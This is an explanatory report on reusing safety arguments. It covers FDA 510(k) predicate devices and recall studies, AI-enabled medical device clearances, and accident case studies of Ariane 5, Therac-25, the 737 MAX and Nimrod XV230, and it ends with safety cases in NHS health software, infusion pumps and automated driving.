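In 1998 the FDA cleared TVT, a mesh sling made by Ethicon that surgeons implant to treat urinary incontinence, based on a comparison with Boston Scientific's ProteGen. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen the following year because of complications, but TVT stayed on the market and became a predicate, or basis for comparison, for other slings. Recalling a predicate does not automatically reopen the clearances that relied on it.

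TVT went on to have a much better record than ProteGen. Because TVT was made of polypropylene and ProteGen of collagen-coated polyester, comparing them had given little reason to think TVT safe, and ProteGen's recall was weak evidence that TVT was dangerous.

Even the most widely used mesh predicates have little public evidence behind them. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two had been on sale before the 1976 law, and the FDA's website had no safety data for them. Six had no summary in the database, although the law requires one. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without details and included no clinical data.

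### Do recalled devices have recalled descendants?

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues studied 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

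We can't conclude much from that percentage alone, because the study began with recalled devices. The comparison with matched controls is more informative. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Chance is unlikely to explain an increase this large, but a bad predicate need not be the cause. For instance, a manufacturer's successive models often share parts and factories, so a single fault can lead to recalls of both the predicate and the device based on it. This may not matter much to a regulator, since a recalled predicate is a useful warning sign in either case.

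*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* found a weaker link using a broader measure that also included the less serious Class II recalls. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the 35,176 devices it studied had been recalled. The probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. Only 0.8% of devices cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, while about 94% cited only predicates without any.

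Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls, while those whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer. This may be because an older predicate's faults have had more time to show up, which would support the railway rule's emphasis on proof in use.

### The defence of the 510(k) route

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reviewed the route at the FDA's request. It concluded that a finding of equivalence generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective, and it recommended replacing the route with a system that combined review before sale with monitoring afterwards. It added that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. The FDA decided to keep the route.

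One reason to keep review by comparison is the number of devices. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA evaluated 13,199 class I and II submissions this way but only 217 original applications for premarket approval, according to figures cited in the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. A full clinical trial for every new infusion pump or catheter would cost a great deal and delay many useful improvements. The law also requires the FDA to consider the least burdensome means of showing equivalence and to request only the information it needs.

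Most cleared devices are not recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* covers devices from 2008 to 2017 and puts the probability of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for the 510(k) route and 32.0% for premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures are 0.9% and 5.8%. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared by comparison had been recalled, and that 11 of the recalls were Class I.

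These figures do not show that comparison is the safer form of review. Devices that need premarket approval are riskier, and doctors and regulators probably watch them more closely. Faults can also exist for some time before anyone reports them. *Framing the failure of medical implants* notes that patients with a failing ASR hip could feel no pain. The way approvals are counted also affects the recall rate. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites recalls at 20 companies that amounted to 17.8% of their 510(k) clearances but only 1.6% of their premarket approvals, the opposite of the nine-year result. The source it cites counted more than 19,000 premarket approvals over 21 years. At the rate of 217 original approvals in five years, most of these must have been supplements, which are approvals of changes to existing devices. Counting every supplement as a device makes the recall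 rate look much lower.

Small changes are also a problem under premarket approval, the stricter route. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Premarket approval also does not always require a randomised trial, as Redberg points out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). Moving all devices to this route would be expensive and would not remove the risk of gradual change.

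The FDA has instead tightened the existing route. In 2013, the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* proposed requiring full applications for metal-on-metal hips, and the agency finalized the requirement in 2016. In 2018 it considered drawing public attention to devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to encourage manufacturers to use newer ones. The recall data give little support for that idea, since older predicates were associated with slightly fewer recalls. Draft guidance from 2023 looks more promising. It advises manufacturers to choose predicates that have performed well and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, which brings the medical test closer to the railway's first criterion.

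### AI-enabled devices

The FDA authorised most AI-enabled medical devices on the American market by comparing each with an earlier device, called a predicate. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 FDA authorisations up to June 2026, of which 96.2% used this route, known as 510(k). Another 40 used De Novo, a route for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Of these 40, 22 created new product categories, in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. A chain of comparisons that starts with a De Novo device at least begins with one that the FDA reviewed in its own right.

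In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of the 141 primary predicates that these devices cited, 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. This is not always a concern. If a manufacturer adds AI noise reduction to a scanner, the previous model of the scanner is a natural predicate. But software that has learned from examples can do badly on patients who differ from those examples, and a predicate without AI provides no evidence about that risk.

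The median predicate was only 2.2 years old. The median review took 151 days for devices compared with a predicate and 372 days for De Novo devices. Finding a predicate can therefore save manufacturers a lot of time, although De Novo devices are also more novel and so probably take longer to assess.

Some devices are cleared by comparison with considerably different products. Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, identified 27 AI devices for intensive care on the American market, 24 of them cleared through 510(k). Most differed modestly from their predicates, for example in having a better algorithm or a narrower group of patients. Three had predicates intended for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image, and two of these three check chest X-rays for badly placed breathing tubes. A new program and its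 predicate may both flag urgent images for a doctor, but accuracy at finding one problem is little evidence of accuracy at finding another, so the new program needs its own tests.

Public evidence from such tests is often limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the devices, and only 2% of those studies were randomised trials. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Their search relied on public records and trial links in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some studies. Many of these devices only sharpen an image or take a measurement, and accuracy may be a more practical test of them than patient survival.

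Two studies link missing evidence to recalls. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of manufacturer.

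In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar raw difference among 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference was much smaller and less certain after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Since nearly all AI devices use the 510(k) route, neither study can show whether another route would have led to fewer recalls.

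AI software also changes more often than a hip implant. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies future updates and gets them authorised in advance. Such a plan could include a fixed standard of accuracy that every update must meet, so that a long series of updates could not slowly make the device worse. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

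## What went wrong when reused safety arguments failed?

Accident investigations can show which step of a safety argument was wrong, while recall figures show only how many approved devices turned out to be faulty. In the four accidents below, engineers trusted a machine for reasons carried over from an earlier machine or from the same machine's past. Only the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 involved a formal safety case. For the Ariane 5 rocket, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers reused designs and the reasoning behind them, and had never written some of that reasoning down.

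### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reported the official inquiry board's findings.

The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one as a backup. Their design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4. Part of that software aligns the unit before launch and has no use in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers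 kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Lions presumed the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

The alignment software calculates a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and stores it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The original engineers had checked for conversions like this that could overflow and found seven variables at risk. Protecting all seven would have pushed the computer past its target maximum load of 80%, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the velocity variable, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

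That was true on Ariane 4 because its trajectory was gentle, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the variable grew in proportion, any value above about 6,550 on Ariane 4 would have been too large on Ariane 5, so even a fourfold margin would not have been enough. The board also found that the engineers had decided against protecting the variable without a full analysis of the values it could reach after lift-off.

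The error was fatal because of a second assumption, that errors come from random hardware faults. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error, which makes sense under that assumption because the other unit will still be working. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so the same error shut down the backup and then, less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

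Several companies and agencies could have noticed the assumption. They had jointly agreed which variables to protect and had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier was therefore not required to test the unit against that trajectory. Outside reviewers had little chance of finding the assumption, because the board found no reference to its justification in the program code, and the project's other documentation was huge. The specification also did not list the unit's operating limits, which are called application conditions in a component safety case.

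Engineers could have revealed the problem on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 launch. They had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Conmy and Bate conclude from this case that context is the hardest part of reusing a component safely. The reused parts received little extra testing because they had not changed.

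### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Only 11 of the machines were in use, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and the records of American and Canadian regulators.

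Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were based on older machines that hospitals had used without a computer. Adding a computer only made them more convenient, and both machines kept their hardware interlocks, which prevent the beam from running when the machine is wrongly set up. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks. But the Therac-25's programmer started from the Therac-6 software and also used some Therac-20 routines. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

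The Therac-25 gave software a much larger role in safety than AECL's older machines had. People at AECL trusted that software to a degree that only the older machines' interlocks could have justified, although the company did not write a safety case that relied on the old software's record. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error that was implicated in two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-20's injury record was almost worthless as evidence about the software, because patients would have been unharmed with or without the error.

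AECL carried out a safety analysis of the Therac-25 in March 1983, using a fault tree. AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The fault tree gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 in a billion that it would select the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

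AECL could have discovered the software's dependence on hardware interlocks by listing every interlock on the Therac-20 and asking what would do the same job on the Therac-25. It could also have run the old software on a test machine with the interlocks disconnected, or counted how often they had tripped during treatment. Frequent trips would have been a warning, even if no patient had been hurt.

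In November 1985, after the first two Therac-25 overdoses, Canada's radiation protection authority asked AECL to add more hardware interlocks and change the software. The other four overdoses happened after this request. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. The machine was recalled in 1987 for design changes that included hardware protection against software errors.

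Checking that a new machine has interlocks may no longer be enough. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A programming error could then both create a hazard and disable the protection against it.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The main source on the aircraft's approval is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

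The FAA approved the MAX in 2017 as a derivative of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess only the parts of an aircraft that it changes and the areas those changes affect. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, which worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with how changes add up, how systems interact or how pilots respond.

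MCAS was one of the changes. The MAX's new engines tended to lift its nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing first designed it for high speeds and extended it to low speeds in March 2016. The review team's chairman said the extension changed a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one.

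Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change, and Boeing kept the classification. But the review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis for any version of the software after the one that covered only high speeds, which Boeing had judged to be the critical case. The written safety assessment still described the earlier system, which had less authority.

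The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only slightly more than 1 degree in that time. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, which would be about 2.4 degrees at the same rate. The captain began to correct this movement with the trim switches about three seconds after it ended, but only partly reversed it.

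The four seconds allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react, both taken from FAA guidance for test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming and how to respond, unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight. So the reaction time had already been reused in a new setting before Boeing applied it to the MAX.

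Boeing also reused its assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally validating them. MCAS had made this failure worse, because a false reading could now move the stabilizer while also setting off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews faced these problems together, but Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce the combination. According to the NTSB, the tests moved the stabilizer directly, without the false reading that would have caused the other warnings.

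The Changed Product Rule left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the reassessment because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS depended on the sensors, and a reading from just one could activate it. To close this gap in the rule, the review team recommended that certification also cover the areas that affect a change.

The MAX's resemblance to other aircraft made closer examination seem less necessary. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The review team found important differences between the two versions. Boeing also justified exceptions to newer rules by arguing that differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might confuse pilots. This assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the earlier model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first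 officer on the Ethiopian flight had started on the MAX without flying the earlier model.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this because it had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of about 1,500 people at Boeing. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The most useful check would have been a simulator test in which unsuspecting airline pilots faced a false sensor reading and every warning it triggered.

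### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot-air pipe. The Ministry of Defence's project team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined why the safety case had missed the danger.

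According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case failed because of a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for so long. The people preparing it were therefore documenting a conclusion they had already reached. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified".

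The list included the danger of fire in the compartment as hazard H73. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader told the inquest the team had graded an explosion there as "improbable". A higher grade would have required further action. The team leader called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. An engineer could have found this flaw by tracing the pipes through the aircraft, without knowing its accident record.

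The Nimrod changed during its long service, although it stayed in the same industry. A modification in about 1979 added another hot-air duct, and one in about 1989 made air-to-air refuelling a permanent capability. The review counted both among the design flaws that contributed to the loss. Flights before 1989 could not show that the aircraft was safe with both modifications.

Even 30 years without a fire of this kind would have been less reassuring than it sounded, because such a fire could kill everyone on board. By the 3/n rule, that record would still be compatible with a rate as high as one fire every 10 years, assuming that the fleet flew about the same number of hours each year. If only the 16 years from 1989 to 2005 were counted, the limit would be about one every 5 years.

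There was also a recent warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The crew landed safely, so the incident could have prompted a new look at what hot air might do to nearby fuel pipes. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts the review's view that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave later listed "prior assumptions of safety" among common faults in military safety cases.

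### The failed assumptions compared

| Type of assumption | Case | What people relied on | Why it was false | Check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of a physical quantity | Ariane 5 (no formal safety case) | The velocity variable would stay within its limit | The new rocket gained horizontal velocity five times as fast | Run the unit with the new trajectory |
| Protection from another part | Therac-25 (no formal safety case) | Software with a good record could keep patients safe | The old machines' interlocks had limited the harm from its errors | Test the software without the interlocks |
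| Human response and severity of failure | 737 MAX (safety assessments, but no formal safety case) | Pilots would quickly correct a false activation | MCAS had more authority, and one fault set off several warnings | Simulate the original fault with unprepared pilots |
| Past service | Nimrod XV230 (formal safety case) | Long service showed that the aircraft was safe | Modifications had added hazards, and the record could not rule out rare fires | Inspect the compartment and resolve every open hazard |

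Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others. The Ariane assumption was a numerical limit, so software could have checked it against the new trajectory if the specification had included both. The Therac-25 assumption was harder to check because engineers had to ask why the old machine was safe as well as what its software did. The 737 MAX assumption, about how long a surprised crew would take to respond, could only be checked by running an experiment with pilots.

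Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 fail the first condition of the three-part test for reusing a component, because the new system did not provide what the old component needed. The 737 MAX also fails the third, because MCAS introduced a hazard that the older 737 did not have. The problem with the Nimrod and the 787 battery was the quality of the evidence, because in both cases a good record was accepted in place of an examination of the actual design.

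### Would a new argument have done better?

In each of these cases, something besides reuse also went wrong, and some of the mistakes could easily have appeared in an argument written from scratch.

Ariane 5 provides the clearest case against reuse. Engineers writing new alignment software for it would have had no reason to keep the software running after lift-off. But they might still have designed both units to shut down after a software error, because the Ariane programme was used to planning for random hardware faults. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering, which is appropriate because the failure depended on several decisions about different parts of the rocket.

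AECL did a new fault tree analysis for the Therac-25, but it left out software errors, so it would also have missed the errors that new software would have contained. Reusing more of the old design would have been safer, because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the harm from at least one of the errors that injured patients. AECL's mistake was to keep part of the Therac-20's software but remove those interlocks.

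A completely new approval of the 737 MAX would have helped in some ways. It would have required an assessment of the whole aircraft, including the sensors, and made it harder to avoid the newer rules on crew warnings. But Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. A new aircraft with a function like MCAS could therefore have received the same "major" classification.

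The Nimrod safety case was new. The people who wrote it had an opportunity to examine an old aircraft afresh, but they were less thorough because they already believed it was safe. Telling them not to reuse an earlier safety case would have made no difference, because they had reused this belief instead.

Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a forgotten operating condition, rather than errors in the code. Engineers can forget a condition whether they write new requirements or copy old ones, but copying adds a danger because requirements that worked before look as if someone has already checked them.

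### How much four accidents can prove

The four cases show how reuse can fail, but not how often it does, because investigators study accidents and few people study a component that moves to a new machine and works. Suppose engineers reuse 1,000 safety arguments and write 100 new ones, and that 1% of the reused arguments and 3% of the new ones lead to an accident. Investigators would then write ten reports about reused arguments and three about new ones, even though the new arguments failed at three times the rate.

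The recall studies of medical devices could compare recalled products with others that stayed on the market, but there is no such comparison group here. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA's certification process had played a major role in airliners' exemplary safety record, with one fatal crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That process allows manufacturers to reuse earlier approvals, so reuse is compatible with a very good record. But the figure does not separate derivative aircraft from new designs, and it reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well.

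Hindsight makes the failed assumptions look more obvious than they were. The Ariane programme's reviews dealt with thousands of potential problems, and the velocity variable was one of them. Engineers have to choose which of many assumptions to test without knowing, as an accident investigator does, which one will matter. Even so, engineers in all four cases had listed the danger or something close to it: the velocity variable on the Ariane, the wrong energy or mode on the Therac-25, a false MCAS activation on the 737 MAX and hazard H73 on the Nimrod. Each time they underestimated how likely or severe it was.

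A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Ariane 5 shows that unchanged software with a good flight record can fail on its first flight in a new rocket. The 737 MAX shows that a manufacturer and a regulator can correctly follow the rules for deciding what to reassess and still miss a fatal interaction. Nimrod XV230 shows that a formal safety case does not prevent this kind of mistake if the people writing it already believe the system is safe.

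## Has the safety case method worked in hospitals, cars and robots?

The Ministry of Defence had used safety cases for years when the one for the Nimrod failed. Hospitals, car makers and robot builders have much less experience with the method, but they have been adopting it too. They borrow a way of arguing, and sometimes a ready-made argument pattern, and supply their own facts. This avoids the mistake made with Ariane 5, where engineers assumed that a fact about the old rocket still held for the new one. However, the method also depends on supports that the older industries had developed, such as trained reviewers and an agreed limit on risk.

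### What the older industries do

Britain's nuclear, railway, offshore oil and defence industries all use safety cases, but civil aviation is divided. Organisations that run air traffic control write safety cases, and Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, publishes a manual for writing them. Aircraft makers instead mostly show that a design complies with set rules and accepted guidance. Sujan and colleagues point out that this side of aviation has extremely low accident rates without requiring safety cases. A hospital manager who wants to learn from airliner safety could reasonably conclude that hospitals need better rules and stricter inspection.

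Fixed rules work well for familiar equipment. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, count more than a thousand standards for medical devices, many of which deal with a single hazard such as electric shock. When technology changes fast, such rules quickly go out of date, and it makes more sense to set a goal and ask the manufacturer to argue in a safety case that the product meets it. The manufacturer still has to follow the relevant standards or give a good reason for departing from them.

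### Infusion pumps in the United States

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as painkillers or nutrients into a patient at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times. In 2010 the agency asked manufacturers, in draft guidance, to present their evidence as a safety case. It issued the final guidance in 2014.

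The FDA guidance only recommends a safety case, though people often describe it as a requirement. Manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law. The pumps also stay on the 510(k) route, where the safety case organises the evidence that any differences from the predicate device are harmless.

The guidance lists four broad hazards, including delivery of the wrong dose and delivery of the wrong drug, and gives many possible causes. Some are specific to infusion pumps. For example, the drug may flow in by gravity if a nurse places the pump much higher than the patient. Others depend on where people use the pump, such as at home, where children or pets can damage it. The manufacturer has to work out which causes apply to its own design and look for more.

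The FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse argument patterns from earlier pumps if they check that the old argument applies. Any newly developed pump should still have its own safety case, because the hazards depend on the design. The agency also wants a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. When it reviews a safety case, it compares the arguments with reported problems with pumps already on the market. This check is valuable because an argument that an alarm will warn the nurse looks much weaker if nurses elsewhere have been missing similar alarms.

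The FDA tried the safety case method on 30 infusion pump submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. According to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, more pumps gained clearance and fewer manufacturers withdrew their submissions. The FDA's review time did not change significantly, but manufacturers took longer to answer its questions. The summary gives no figures for these changes.

More clearances could mean that manufacturers had explained safe pumps better or had become better at persuading reviewers. Only data on harm to patients could show which, and Sujan and Habli reported in 2021 that nobody had evaluated the effect on adverse events. Such an evaluation would now be difficult because the FDA also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers as part of the same initiative, and a fall in injuries might have come from those inspections.

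### Two safety cases for each NHS product

England's National Health Service (NHS) has applied the method more widely. A 2004 report on its national computer programme found no formal risk assessment and no system for managing clinical safety. Officials responded by adapting ideas from the general standard IEC 61508 and the Ministry of Defence's safety standard into a pair of standards, which the NHS first introduced in 2009.

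The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and related devices, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that use the products. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to oversee the work. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that the manufacturer writes one safety case that every customer can use, and each customer then writes its own for the way it will use the product.

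A component's supplier and its integrator divide the work in the same way. The smart infusion pump, which checks each dose against a digital drug library, shows why the integrator's part is necessary. The manufacturer can show that the pump reads the library correctly, but hospital staff often write the library themselves. If two wards list the same drug at different concentrations, a doctor who moves between them may choose the wrong concentration even though the pump is working perfectly. Only the hospital can find this hazard.

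In practice, NHS organisations often lack safety cases for the products they use. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Those 204 reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where the organisations could report the status of their products, 17.3% of deployments had both safety cases and about 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations had both for every product they used, and 16 had no safety cases.

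A product with a missing document isn't necessarily dangerous. Some products may have had an informal check, and organisations keep such poor records that a few safety cases may exist that no one can find. But an undocumented check is of little use to a successor or an outside reviewer, and a safety case is meant, among its main purposes, to make reasoning available to other people.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards. This means taking them into account, which is a weaker duty than complying with them, so the researchers' description of the standards as legal requirements needs some qualification. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to impose a full duty to comply, including on suppliers. No central body monitors compliance at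 present, and in 2021 the NHS enforced the standards only for systems that connected directly to its national infrastructure.

Staffing is another reason for the low figures. A follow-up analysis, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent safety officers. The average trust in the original survey used about 107 products, so each full-time post would cover about 80. This probably overstates the time available, because most officers have other duties. Some organisations refused to answer the original survey, citing crime prevention, which the researchers took as a sign that those organisations had misunderstood what clinical safety meant.

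NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 on the two standards written for health care. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, with stronger tracking of compliance, and all found gaps, including on AI. They also concluded that no existing standard from elsewhere could replace these two. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

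### What hospitals lacked

Most of all, hospitals lacked an agreed limit on risk. The British industries that use safety cases share the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This is hard to apply, but it gives the writer and the reviewer of a safety case the same question to answer. Hospitals kept registers of risks but did not normally have to show that they had reduced any of them to an acceptable level. Improvement teams decided for themselves which risks to tackle and when to stop.

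A hospital also can't simply copy the industrial rule. An oil company can leave a field undeveloped if making it safe would cost too much, but a hospital has to treat the patients who arrive, on a budget set by the government. Closing a ward to remove one risk may create a worse one for the people who would have been treated there.

Hospitals also relied heavily on results such as death rates and on incident reports to find risks, and these show where patients have already been harmed. A safety case requires people to find hazards before they cause harm. This takes practice, and few hospital staff had any. When the NHS body in charge of the software standards set up its requirements, it had to recruit safety engineers from other industries to help.

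Sujan and Habli cite an Australian report that lists five conditions for a successful safety case regime:

- Companies already have a framework for managing hazards.
- The law requires them to make their case to a regulator.
- The regulator is competent and independent.
- The workforce takes part.
- The operator has a general duty of care.

They conclude that most health systems do not meet these conditions. For example, several regulators oversee the NHS, with overlapping responsibilities and different methods. Britain's railways were also fragmented after privatisation, but the company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases. This gave one organisation both a reason and the authority to look for conflicts between them.

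The Health Foundation, a British charity, commissioned a 2012 review of safety cases in six industries, which Sujan and colleagues later developed into their own study. The charity saw benefits for hospitals, such as getting clinicians from different professions to discuss risk in a structured way. It also warned that the wrong people might write the safety cases, or that the work might become a paper exercise. Low compliance in the NHS suggests there was also a risk that safety cases would not be written at all.

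Trials in hospitals have been more modest than a full safety case regime. In one, researchers helped staff write a safety case for the handover from day to night teams, and they used it to find and discuss risks without setting an acceptable level of risk. Another programme, Safer Clinical Systems, taught hospital teams to use failure modes and effects analysis and other industrial techniques. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* examined 42 risk controls that teams in four hospitals had planned under this programme between 2014 and 2016. Such trials can show whether clinicians can use the techniques, but not whether a regulator could rely on the result.

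Sujan and colleagues recommend that hospitals start by using safety cases to describe their risks, without having to prove that a service is acceptably safe. Hospital managers would need a promise that regulators won't punish them for being honest. This seems a sensible way to start, but it drops the part of the method that lets a regulator refuse permission, so a hospital could comply fully by describing a serious risk clearly and then leaving it in place.

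### Cars and the limits of a shared pattern

Car makers adopted safety cases through ISO 26262, which requires one for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Sujan and colleagues found that many early ones concentrated on whether engineers had followed the standard's process. Some companies treated the safety case as just a place to store documents. Others wanted an argument for why the documents showed that the remaining risk was acceptable. The industry had published no evidence on the value of either approach.

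MISRA, a consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, adapted a general pattern in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). It first drew up an argument for any public service, such as a hospital or a railway, and then reworked it for cars.

| Part of the argument | Any public service | Car on public roads |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The parties have taken all appropriate measures to prevent harm | Unchanged apart from the name of the service |
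| Users | End users | Driver and passengers |
| What delivers the service | For example, a train or an aircraft | The vehicle |
| Support | Auxiliary services, such as ambulances for a hospital | Roads, traffic lights, charging points, crossing patrols |
| Intended environment | Left blank | Public roads, within the limits set for the vehicle |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Left blank | Still left blank |

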